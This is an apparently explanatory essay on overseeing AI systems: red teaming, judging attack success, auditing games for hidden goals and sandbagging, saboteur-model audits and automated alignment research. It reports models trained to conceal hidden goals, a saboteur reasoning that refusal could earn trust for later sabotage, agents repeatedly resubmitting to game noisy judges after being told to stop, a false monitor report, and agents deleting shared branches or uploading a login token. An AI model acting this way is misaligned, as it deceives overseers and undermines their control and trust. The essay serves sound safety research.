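They recommend comparing any such procedure with accepting whatever the model says, which is harder to beat than it sounds. If a model is right 90 times out of 100, accepting everything scores 90%. A checker who catches four of the ten errors but wrongly rejects five of the 90 correct answers scores 89%. Human checking improves the score only if the checker's corrections are right more often than wrong.

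People still have this kind of knowledge in open-ended work. Epoch's staff know what they would be willing to publish, just as users of coding agents know which files belong to a colleague. Some of this knowledge could go into a model's instructions, but the television task suggests that information alone may not be enough. The agent had the advertiser's contract in its files and could have learned from it that the offer needed approval.

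The DeepMind researchers make a more basic argument for keeping people involved. Values change, and something is a human value only if people hold it, so AI systems will have to keep consulting people in new situations. A critic replied that a sufficiently good AI could predict what a committee of people would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. That may be true in principle, but some committees would still have to meet to test the predictions.

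People who check an AI grader also need a sensible way to spend their time. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which people from psychology and computer science checked an AI system's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

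They were happier when they worked out where the AI was strong or weak and looked for points it had awarded unfairly, or when they concentrated on borderline grades. Some chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. The workshops didn't measure which approach found the most errors, but choosing easy tests seems unlikely to, since tests that are easy for a person may also be easy for the AI. Looking for known weaknesses is a better use of 20 minutes if the checker also marks a few tests chosen at random, because the AI may be making mistakes that nobody has thought to look for.

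## Red teaming AI systems

Graders check whatever an AI system produces, while red teamers search for ways the system can fail or be misused, ideally before anyone else finds them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Computer security specialists later took up the idea, and it spread through the AI industry after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

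Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. One of its tests, which Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, shows the five parts of the job:

1. Imagining a harm. The team thought an image generator might reproduce stereotypes about men and women.
2. Generating variants. They wrote prompts about people in everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning anyone's gender.
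3. Running them. They sent each prompt 50 times, because the generator draws a different picture each time.
4. Judging the results. They labelled the gender of the people in the pictures by hand.
5. Deciding whether it matters. Somebody has to decide whether a lopsided result is serious enough to fix, which depends on how people will use the product.

### What researchers have asked red teamers

Two interview studies come closest to a task analysis of this work. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Ten worked at technology companies and five were university researchers. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of test prompts. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so this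 study mostly describes academic research.

Few of these people had much experience. More than half of the first group had been red teaming for less than a year, and none had done it for more than four. The fire commanders in the 1985 study averaged 23 years of experience. The field of red teaming is too young for anyone to have that much, which left the interviewers with less tacit knowledge to find.

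Ren and colleagues asked about a typical day, testing strategies, automated tools and the stress of seeing harmful material. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues read each person's published work beforehand and asked about the choices behind it, so that people would be less likely to describe an idealised version of their job. This is closer to the critical decision method, but published papers mostly leave out the dead ends. Neither study took people back through one attack, decision by decision, so both provide much more information about people's working conditions and opinions than about the cues they noticed.

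An earlier study, *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), also asked about the practice in general: what red teaming is, why people do it and which techniques they use. Nobody appears to have published a full cognitive task analysis of red teamers, or of any other AI overseers, although companies may have done such work privately. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues at Microsoft complain in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that "we know far too little about this work". They point out that companies have little incentive to disclose their practices and that confidentiality agreements may bind employees.

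### Choosing what to look for

Twenty of the 22 people in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study treated red teaming as a search through a space of possible prompts that is far too big to cover. Ten reused existing datasets, and usually accepted the harm categories that came with them. Personal judgment also narrowed the search. One person concentrated on illegal activity because he thought fake news about celebrities was less serious. Another was on a team building a dataset about social stigmas, and kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

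Company testers often had less choice about what to test. At one social media platform, four people divided up a list of keywords and discussed only those. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand restricted terms. The expert wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them, a method that misses any harm not on the list.

Knowing the system well can also narrow a tester's search. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that testers who know how their coworkers trained a model tend to look for bugs where the training suggests, which is also where the defenders expect.

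Somebody also has to choose a target for an automated attacker. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave one attacking model 45 versions of its instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five models, including the attacker itself. The instructions named physical harm, psychological harm or loss of autonomy, with varying precision. A typical change in the kind of harm changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change in the model under attack. A good safety result may therefore depend nearly as much on what the testers looked for as on the model.

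More precise instructions did not reliably help. Naming one specific harm raised the success rate for psychological harm from 20.7% to 22.7% but lowered it for the other two harms. Instructions with examples did better than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), but all 45 versions came from five source texts, so something else about those texts could explain the difference.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that people still shape automated red teaming through the instructions they write. But in their experiment, a model rewrote source texts that people had chosen, and people took the harms from a published list. The experiment doesn't test whether a model could choose what to look for as well as a person.

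Microsoft's red team sees defining new harms as part of its job. When models became more persuasive, for example, the team investigated whether a scammer could use one to hold convincing spoken conversations with victims. The team could not have identified this potential harm through standard safety tests, because those tests measure harms people have already defined.

### Generating and running the attacks

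Automated tools are most useful once someone has chosen which harm to test for. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT rewrites prompts, sends them and scores the replies. The company built it because it had too many products to test by hand. Automated tools can also run a prompt many times to measure how often a failure occurs.

Newer systems also automate the planning. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent that turns an operator's goals into a set of tests, using more than 45 attack strategies. A small case study took about three hours. The developers estimate that a comprehensive assessment takes days rather than weeks, freeing the operator to think about strategy. They also acknowledge that the agent can misinterpret its goals and that no fixed catalogue of attacks is complete.

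Of 15 testers whom Ren and colleagues asked about automated tools, 11 had high hopes for them but did not rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Good examples were scarce, so one tester persuaded his team to use ChatGPT to produce variants of them. These interviews predate the 2026 systems, so the complaints may be partly out of date.

Evidence on whether people or machines make better attackers is mixed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that people consistently outperform automated methods in tests of leading models. A few months later, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reported that advanced agents could beat most human teams on a new set of security challenges. The best agent would have placed second among the top ten teams, at a cost of $96.32.

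The two findings are compatible because the organisers of a security contest know that each challenge has a solution, while a red teamer often doesn't know whether there is anything to find. In the contest, challenges that were hard for people were also not always hard for agents, and vice versa, which is a good reason to use both people and agents even where the agents score higher.

A tester also has to know when to give up on an approach. *AEGIS* (2026) compared AI tools for attacking computer networks with what a skilled tester would typically do. One tool kept working on weaknesses that yielded little, when the researchers would have expected a person to move on. But this comparison relied on the researchers' judgment of expert behaviour. Interviewing experienced testers about the same network would be more convincing, and could reveal which cues they use to decide that an approach isn't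 worth continuing.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees were unsure whether an attack had succeeded in cases like a chatbot answering a request for bomb-making instructions with useless fiction. Some could not decide whether quoting a pop song's lyrics counted as a copyright violation. A researcher working abroad struggled with prompts about cannabis because the law there differed from his home country's. Others had seen replies that began with a refusal but then gave a harmful answer.

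Many published studies leave the question to software. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 replies from two older models. One of the researchers had labelled the replies by hand and counted 48 successful attacks. The published counts give these error rates for four of the evaluators:

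| Evaluator | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 15% | 2.7% | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6% | 2.0% | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 44% | 0.6% | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 73% | 4.5% | 78% |

The choice of evaluator could change which model appeared more vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 more vulnerable than Llama-3, OpenAI Moderation rated it less vulnerable, and the human labels showed little difference. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, so it missed most of the fake news. It also flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

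Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. The phrase search counts anything that isn't a refusal as a success, even an obviously absurd fake news story about pirates. The human labeller required fake news to be capable of causing harm, but counted instructions for weapons or hacking even if they would not work. An AI judge with written criteria agreed best with these labels (kappa 0.81). However, one person's labels aren't definitive, and newer judges may do better.

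*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four AI judges did only slightly better than chance when people checked their verdicts. The judges should do much better in ordinary use, because this test included only replies that another automated judge had considered harmful. People rated 5,205 of these 6,642 replies as harmless. (The paper once gives this share as 22%, but its own counts make it 78%.) In Wan and colleagues' less selective sample, all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies. AI judges therefore seem to handle most replies well and do badly on a small number of difficult ones.

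Unfortunately, some automated attacks are good at finding that remainder. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts against a perfectly safe model. The chance that the judge flags at least one is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Some attacks make up to 10,000 attempts per request, so if a single flagged reply counts as success, the attack will appear to work most of the time. A person who reads the flagged replies can catch those flagged by mistake.

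Even with a perfect judge, some success rates would not be comparable. An attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 63% of sets of 100 attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn against comparing one attack's success rate on single attempts with another's rate of succeeding at least once in many attempts. The second attack may look stronger only because the tester tried it more often.

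AI judges do much better when success means that an agent carried out a particular action. For *SynChain* (2026), people reviewed 100 records of attacks on agents without seeing the AI judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge on 96 (kappa 0.91). The judge missed no successful attacks but counted four failed ones as successful. Transcript readers also agreed more often on what an agent did than on how to label it.

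### Microsoft's reasons for keeping people

Bullwinkel and colleagues give three more reasons automation should not replace human red teamers: subject expertise, cultural competence and emotional intelligence. They base these on experience rather than an experiment.

They write that AI judges can recognise hate speech but are less reliable in fields that require expertise, such as medicine and weapons. This argument has probably weakened since January 2025, as models have learned much more about specialised subjects. Human testers often lack this expertise too. The researcher who labelled replies for Wan and colleagues could not always tell whether claims about an unfamiliar country were false. None of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. So in many projects, the practical alternative to an AI judge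 is a computer scientist rather than a chemist or a doctor.

The argument about culture has held up better, mainly because the newer studies hardly test it. Microsoft found that a model with safety training only in English also refused harmful requests surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But a translated test can still miss cultural differences. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues noted that replying "that's a good question" is normal in English but sounds strange in Korean. Wan and colleagues used only English prompts, so we can't tell from their results whether automated evaluators notice such differences.

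Testers use emotional intelligence when they play a distressed user, such as someone who has lost a loved one, and consider how the chatbot's reply would feel. To automate this, developers would have to check a model's predictions of those feelings against real people's reactions, as in grading. Even experts can misjudge how users will feel. When one company built a therapy chatbot with help from psychologists, the standard psychological questionnaires it sent often confused or dissatisfied users.

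This part of the work can also harm the people who do it. Ren and colleagues found that most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who reviewed violent or sexual material. One interviewee described managers gradually moving the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women, partly because men had complained of its effects. Having a model sort such material first could reduce how much of it people have to see, a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure.

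### Deciding what matters and when to stop

A red teamer who finds a serious problem may not get to decide what happens next. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said that red teaming began only after the product was built, when changes are expensive. Majumdar and colleagues argue that it should begin much earlier, by asking whether a product needs AI at all.

In one project, testers paused the sensors that supplied an AI weather system and generated false disaster reports. Managers first thought the reports might be useful for promotion. Later they angrily ordered the testers to stop because they wanted the defending team to win, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. The published interview only outlines the incident. A critical decision interview could have revealed how the testers found the weakness, when they realised how serious it was, and what might have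 persuaded the managers.

One e-commerce company set its priorities differently, according to an employee. It aimed to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety, since that would be enough to avoid regulators' attention. Faster testing would not change that decision.

Even without such pressure, it is hard to know when to stop. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), red teamers mainly aim to cover a system's whole "harm surface", all the ways it could do harm. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues thought this impossible because new kinds of attack keep appearing. Bullwinkel and colleagues agree that the work is never complete, and suggest alternating rounds of attacks and repairs until breaking the system would cost an attacker more than it is worth.

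The formula for checking transcripts also gives the number of tests needed to find a specific harm. If a harmful reply occurs once in 100 attempts, 299 independent tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it occurs once in a million, the same chance requires about three million tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight sets of tests and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

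Automation makes it practical to run many tests, but the number of tests is a good measure of the evidence only if they are independent and resemble what real users and attackers will do. Many tests are not independent. One person who had reused a popular dataset said that most of its 100 or more harmful actions were the same few actions reworded. A million generated variants of those actions would add much less evidence than a million independent tests.

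## Auditing a model for hidden goals

Alignment auditors, unlike red teamers who look for harmful things a system can do, check whether a model that seems to behave well is pursuing an aim its developers never intended. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, compare such a model to a corporate spy who does the job well while quietly gathering influence. Checking the spy's work would therefore reveal little.

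An auditor who finds no hidden goal in a real model can't tell whether the model has none or the audit missed it. Researchers avoid this problem with an auditing game. One team trains a model with a secret goal, and other teams, who know nothing about the training, try to discover it. Because the first team knows the goal, it can check the other teams' answers.

### The model that put chocolate in recipes

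The secret goal in Marks and colleagues' game involved reward models, which developers often use to train chatbots. A reward model imitates human ratings to score a chatbot's answers. Marks and colleagues invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles, papers and memos about these mistakes, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them.

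The model also exploited the other five, and even new ones it read about in a news article during a conversation. It had therefore learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models would score highly, not just 47 habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim when questioned.

Four teams investigated the model for up to three days. They began with an open search and were then supposed to explain one odd behaviour (the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself) and list other behaviours with the same cause. To win, a team had to name the cause and more than 90% of the 52 mistakes.

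| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Hours with anyone at work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | Inspected the model's internal features | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Same as team 1 | Catalogued odd behaviours, then inspected features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Same, but without the feature tool | Got the model to leak key words, then searched the data | 6 | 10 |
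| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it | 14+ | 70+ |

The 90 minutes was the time of the fastest person in a larger group, and a typical auditor would probably need much longer. Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team, but a researcher in New York found the answer before most of the others, in California, were awake. Marks and colleagues then split the team in two.

### Clues, and clues that nobody understood

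The feature tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features and shows which training texts activate each one. The New York researcher entered a sentence describing an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at the features it activated. One of them led to the made-up documents about reward models. The researcher went through almost 200 features to find it, having started from the activity at the full stop. Starting from the word "behaviors" would have been much faster.

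Marks and colleagues later found that they had not needed to look inside the model. When they searched the training data by meaning, using the same sentence, the 20th result was one of the made-up documents. But the feature tool worked in some cases where this search failed, such as when they started from a recipe containing chocolate.

Team 2 started from behaviour that seemed odd, such as film recommendations at the end of unrelated answers. They found a feature that was active at these abrupt changes of subject and examined similar features. Eventually they entered a list of all the strange behaviours they had noticed, and the eighth most active feature was about reward models.

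Team 3 had the model continue a private note that began by listing what it "should remember not to mention". They read hundreds of continuations and noticed that reward models and the same Oxford study kept coming up. They were about to search the training data for these terms, but a search for "Carlos Mendoza" found the fake documents first. The software that wrote the documents had used that name too often.

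The teams also missed or misunderstood some clues. When Team 3 ran the model without a prompt, a few of the long texts it produced briefly mentioned the reward models' mistakes, but nobody noticed. The model often added facts in brackets, such as the atomic number of gold, because the fake documents said reward models gave them higher scores. Some auditors searched these numbers for coded messages. Team 4 found that the model rated its own sycophancy, its tendency to say what pleases, at 8.5 out of 10 on average. That was close to the answer, but the team couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each strange habit into the model. With the training data, they could have ruled this out for many of the habits.

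Marks and colleagues mostly describe the steps that led to the answer, so their account doesn't show how the auditors decided to drop a lead.

For the teams with data, the game was probably easier than a real audit. One in 10,000 documents they received stated the secret outright, whereas a real model's aim might not be written down anywhere. Everyone also knew there was something to find. Four teams of different sizes are too few to show which technique works best. But team 4's result should concern outside evaluators, who often can't access a model's internals or training data.

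An auditing game can't measure false alarms if every model in it is hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) avoids this problem by mixing honest models with models that deliberately do badly on tests. To win outright, the investigators had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every model that was doing it and at 50% or less for every honest model. A referee also had to find their evidence clear enough. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that access to the models' answers alone was not enough in this game either.

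### Agents as auditors

People can't replay a game once they know the answer, and there are few expert auditors. AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic described three agents that each do a different part of an audit:

- An investigator played the 2025 game with tools for chatting, searching the training data and inspecting features. It found the hidden goal in 13% of runs.
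- An evaluation agent built tests for a behaviour that a researcher had described. In 88% of runs, its test could tell models with the behaviour from models without it.
- A red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

The agents had very different tasks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, testing for a behaviour that somebody has already named is much easier than working out what is wrong with a model.

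The investigator tended to fixate on its first idea. Anthropic therefore ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If the runs had been independent, the chance that at least one of *n* would succeed is:

1 − 0.87ⁿ

That is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. If "many" means well over four, either the investigators tended to pursue the same wrong ideas, or the pooling step sometimes missed a right answer that an investigator had found. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

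All three human teams with access to the training data had succeeded. Anthropic notes that the agents sometimes failed in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation.

### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

AuditBench, released in March 2026, replaces the single game with 56. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or becoming drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. They trained each behaviour into four versions of Llama 3.3 70B in different ways, then trained all the models not to confess. They report that before this second step, models trained on documents describing their behaviour admitted it on about 51% of test prompts, and that the stronger form of training against confessing reduced this to about 2%.

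The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. Using only ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave it one extra tool at a time.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues plain text outside a conversation | 34.5–35.0% |
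| The same, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

(The first figure for text completion is a range because Sheshadri and colleagues give it for several similar tools together.)

Two of these tools made the agent worse, although both can produce real evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues compared what the tools revealed with what the agent did next and found problems at several points.

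In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could choose the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have said anyway. The version with a second model did so much better largely because it no longer left this work to the agent.

Tools could also distract the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as usual, and in half of those runs it used the questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. The summaries made it better at finding models that agree with users' errors (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but worse at finding models with strong views on animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60). When the agent used the tool for making models more honest, models often confessed to faults they did not have.

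In other cases the agent had the right evidence and misread it. Petri's summaries of the increasingly peppy model described its enthusiasm directly, but the agent took this for sycophancy. Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only passed the tests. Its internal features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Air traffic controllers sometimes misused the information on their radar displays in much the same way.

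A good clue can still make the difference if the agent follows it up. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent almost never discovered this by conversation. When a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent tried out different affiliations and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. (This worked on models with the weaker training against confession.)

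The hardest group of models had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. On these models, the best tool added only 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 tools did worse than conversation alone. Nobody knows which group most resembles a future model with a real hidden goal.

AuditBench doesn't compare its agents with human auditors, so it doesn't show that people would read the evidence better. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may make fewer of these mistakes, and today's leading models are far more capable than Haiku 4.5.

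### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Anthropic uses Claude models to help build later ones, so a model with the goal of harming the company would have many opportunities. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company's audit would catch such a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign versions. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to say which versions were saboteurs.

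The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. Those lower estimates did not fully clear the benign models. One benign model had written a false and misleading report while acting as a monitor, and in a real audit the researcher would have investigated further.

An agent had done most of the work before the researcher's two hours began. It used about 700 sets of starting instructions to produce roughly 2,100 test conversations, scored each one for different kinds of bad behaviour, and wrote a report on each model. The researcher would have had less than four seconds per conversation to read them all in two hours.

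When the agent worked on its own, though, its report and average scores pointed to only one of the saboteurs, the one trained to do as much damage as possible. In its notes and scores for individual transcripts, the agent almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, including sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of these notes and scores.

Averages can hide rare events. Suppose a model often behaves a little strangely, so its transcripts score 3 out of 10 on average. If it then openly commits sabotage in ten of 1,000 transcripts, and those ten score 10, the average rises only to 3.07. The researcher instead sorted the transcripts by score and read some of the highest. Transcripts the agent had scored as bizarre were particularly useful.

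An employee pressed one of these saboteurs to release another AI model without authorisation, and it correctly refused. But its written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, and that refusing might earn trust it could use for sabotage later. A reader who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the saboteur's favour.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that a person was necessary. That is true of the audit as they ran it, but another agent could also read the highest-scoring transcripts, and they didn't test this. Deciding what the transcripts together show about the model may be harder to automate. The benign model's false report was alarming too, and an auditor who judged every model by its worst transcript might have called it a saboteur. The researcher looked for other clear examples, found none, and stayed below 50% confidence that it was one.

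The test was unusually hard in one way, because the benign models behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases. If the benign models had behaved as well, the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs. In most other ways the test was easy, since the saboteurs sometimes acted openly and also sabotaged some work unrelated to Anthropic. Even so, the researcher missed some evidence. When one model had to continue the words "The next time I'm deployed", it wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

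A more careful saboteur could do slightly poor work that looks like honest mistakes. No single transcript would then prove sabotage, and an auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents do this effectively.

### Agents that fix what audits find

Once an audit has found a problem, somebody has to train it out of the model. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents can now do much of this work, at least for problems that a benchmark can score. They chose ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing the results.

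The agents' score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 90% has closed three-quarters of the gap to 100%. Each problem had three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve results on even one benchmark scored zero overall. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on larger models.

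For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on proposals. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The researchers were at a serious disadvantage, however, because they couldn't test their ideas and improve them. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. Some of those ideas may have needed only a small correction that one trial would have revealed. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%, but the human figure is an average. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat the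 contest as a direct comparison.

Another 30 runs started from a human idea, and in 30 more the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents didn't need a researcher to choose their direction. It doesn't show that they could do without human ideas, because both groups had read the same published research, and on sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one technique from it. The agents given a human idea could also abandon it after a fair try.

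People had already done the part that required the most judgment. They decided which ten problems mattered, chose benchmarks for them and checked examples by hand before admitting each one. The study's other title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the result more precisely. The checks on side effects also had gaps. Instruction-following ability fell in all ten of the reported models, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, but these methods still passed because the test could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

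A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent had rerun the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

### Work that reviewers can't reliably judge

Chen and colleagues chose problems with benchmarks partly because of an argument by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is consistently wrong in some way. Deciding whether test results show that a new model is safe may be such a task. They argue that automating this kind of research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of the agents is trying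 to deceive anyone.

They argue that if agents learn from people who reward research that looks right and correct the errors they can see, the agents' remaining errors will increasingly be the kind that people miss. Some of these may be mistakes that no human researcher would make. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file that the model under test can read, which would reveal the purpose of the test.

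Combining results is also a problem, even if each result is sound. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they fail together is at least 10%. Papers written by copies of the same model probably share more such assumptions than papers by different people.

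Scientists make shared mistakes too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research can't rely on such correction, because developers might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous model. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the feedback comes too late to learn from.

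This argument is about future systems, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. But reviewers already struggled in a small study that Arcadia Impact published in August 2026. In one of its automated research projects, a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had done valuable work, but one had made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row to exploit random variation in the scores. In a repeat of another project, the researcher dismissed the whole run and missed some real work. Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions, and their language became harder to understand as the run went on.

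Arcadia Impact found these episodes by copying an agent's conversation partway through and asking the copy what its goal was. The critical decision method includes a similar question. The agent that was making repeated submissions answered frankly, but a less honest agent could lie, so Arcadia Impact doesn't rely on the answers alone.

In the worst of the three projects, scores from AI judges were the only measure of success. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, but they soon noticed that the judges gave the same text different scores, and kept resubmitting theirs. They continued after the researchers told them to stop. The assignment also fixed the post's conclusion in advance, which may have suggested that honesty didn't matter much. In the most successful project, the agents reached the top score almost immediately. With nothing left to gain from the official measure, they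 invented harder tests and produced a useful result.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how much reviewers miss with an exercise very similar to an auditing game. One team would instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with the help of other agents. They also propose giving agents research problems that people have already solved, but too recently for the solutions to be in the agents' training data.

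## Which parts of oversight can be handed to AI

Air traffic controllers and auditors of AI models both do skilled work, but a controller's work is much easier to automate. A controller finds out within minutes whether two aircraft passed safely, whereas an auditor who clears a model may never learn whether it had a hidden goal. Six questions bring out the differences that matter most for automation:

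1. Are the cues in the record that the AI sees? A monitor can't use a fact that nobody wrote down.
2. Does feedback show who was right? Without it, neither people nor models can learn from their mistakes, and nobody can measure a miss rate.
3. Do people exercise the judgment in practice? If they mostly click "approve", an AI system has little to beat, and their past decisions are poor examples to learn from.
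4. Can the system under review shape the evidence about itself?
5. Do the checker and the system it checks share blind spots?
6. Can somebody undo a mistake?

| Job | Cues in the record? | Feedback? | Do people use the judgment? | Can the system shape the evidence? | Shared blind spots? | Can somebody undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire commanders | Few | Yes, within minutes | Yes | No | Does not apply | Rarely |
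| Neonatal nurses | Some, but often not the "look of the baby" | Usually, fairly soon | Yes | No | Does not apply | A false alarm, yes; a long delay, often not |
| Air traffic controllers | Most | Yes, within minutes | Yes | No | Does not apply | If someone notices in time |
| Approving agent actions | Often not the user's limits | For visible damage, but not always for leaks | Seldom for prompts, more for plans | Yes | Likely | Depends on the command |
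| Reading transcripts | Most, but models write down less reasoning | Rarely | Yes, on the share they have time to read | Yes | Likely | The verdict, but not the agent's action |
| Grading open-ended work | The work is, but the standard often isn't | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually, by regrading |
| Red teaming | Most, once someone has chosen a harm | When an attack works, but not when a harm goes unfound | Yes | Yes, if it suspects a test | Likely | Before release |
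| Auditing for hidden goals | Only with enough access | Only when researchers planted the goal | Yes, but few people can | Yes | Likely | Before release |

(The answers are rough judgments from the studies of each job. A fire, a baby and a pair of aircraft have no blind spots to share.)

The fourth column of answers separates the three classic jobs from the five kinds of AI oversight. A fire can mislead a commander, but an AI agent also writes much of the record that its overseers read. This can cause trouble even when the agent doesn't intend to deceive. The agent that submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom with a crude 3D model may have been trying to do well.

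Even within one job, some mistakes are easier to undo than others. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents did things their users hadn't intended. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Anyone with a copy of a branch can restore it. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. The engineer can cancel the token, but can't undo anything someone has already done with it. In a third, an agent tried to restructure a live database, which can destroy data that hasn't been backed up yet.

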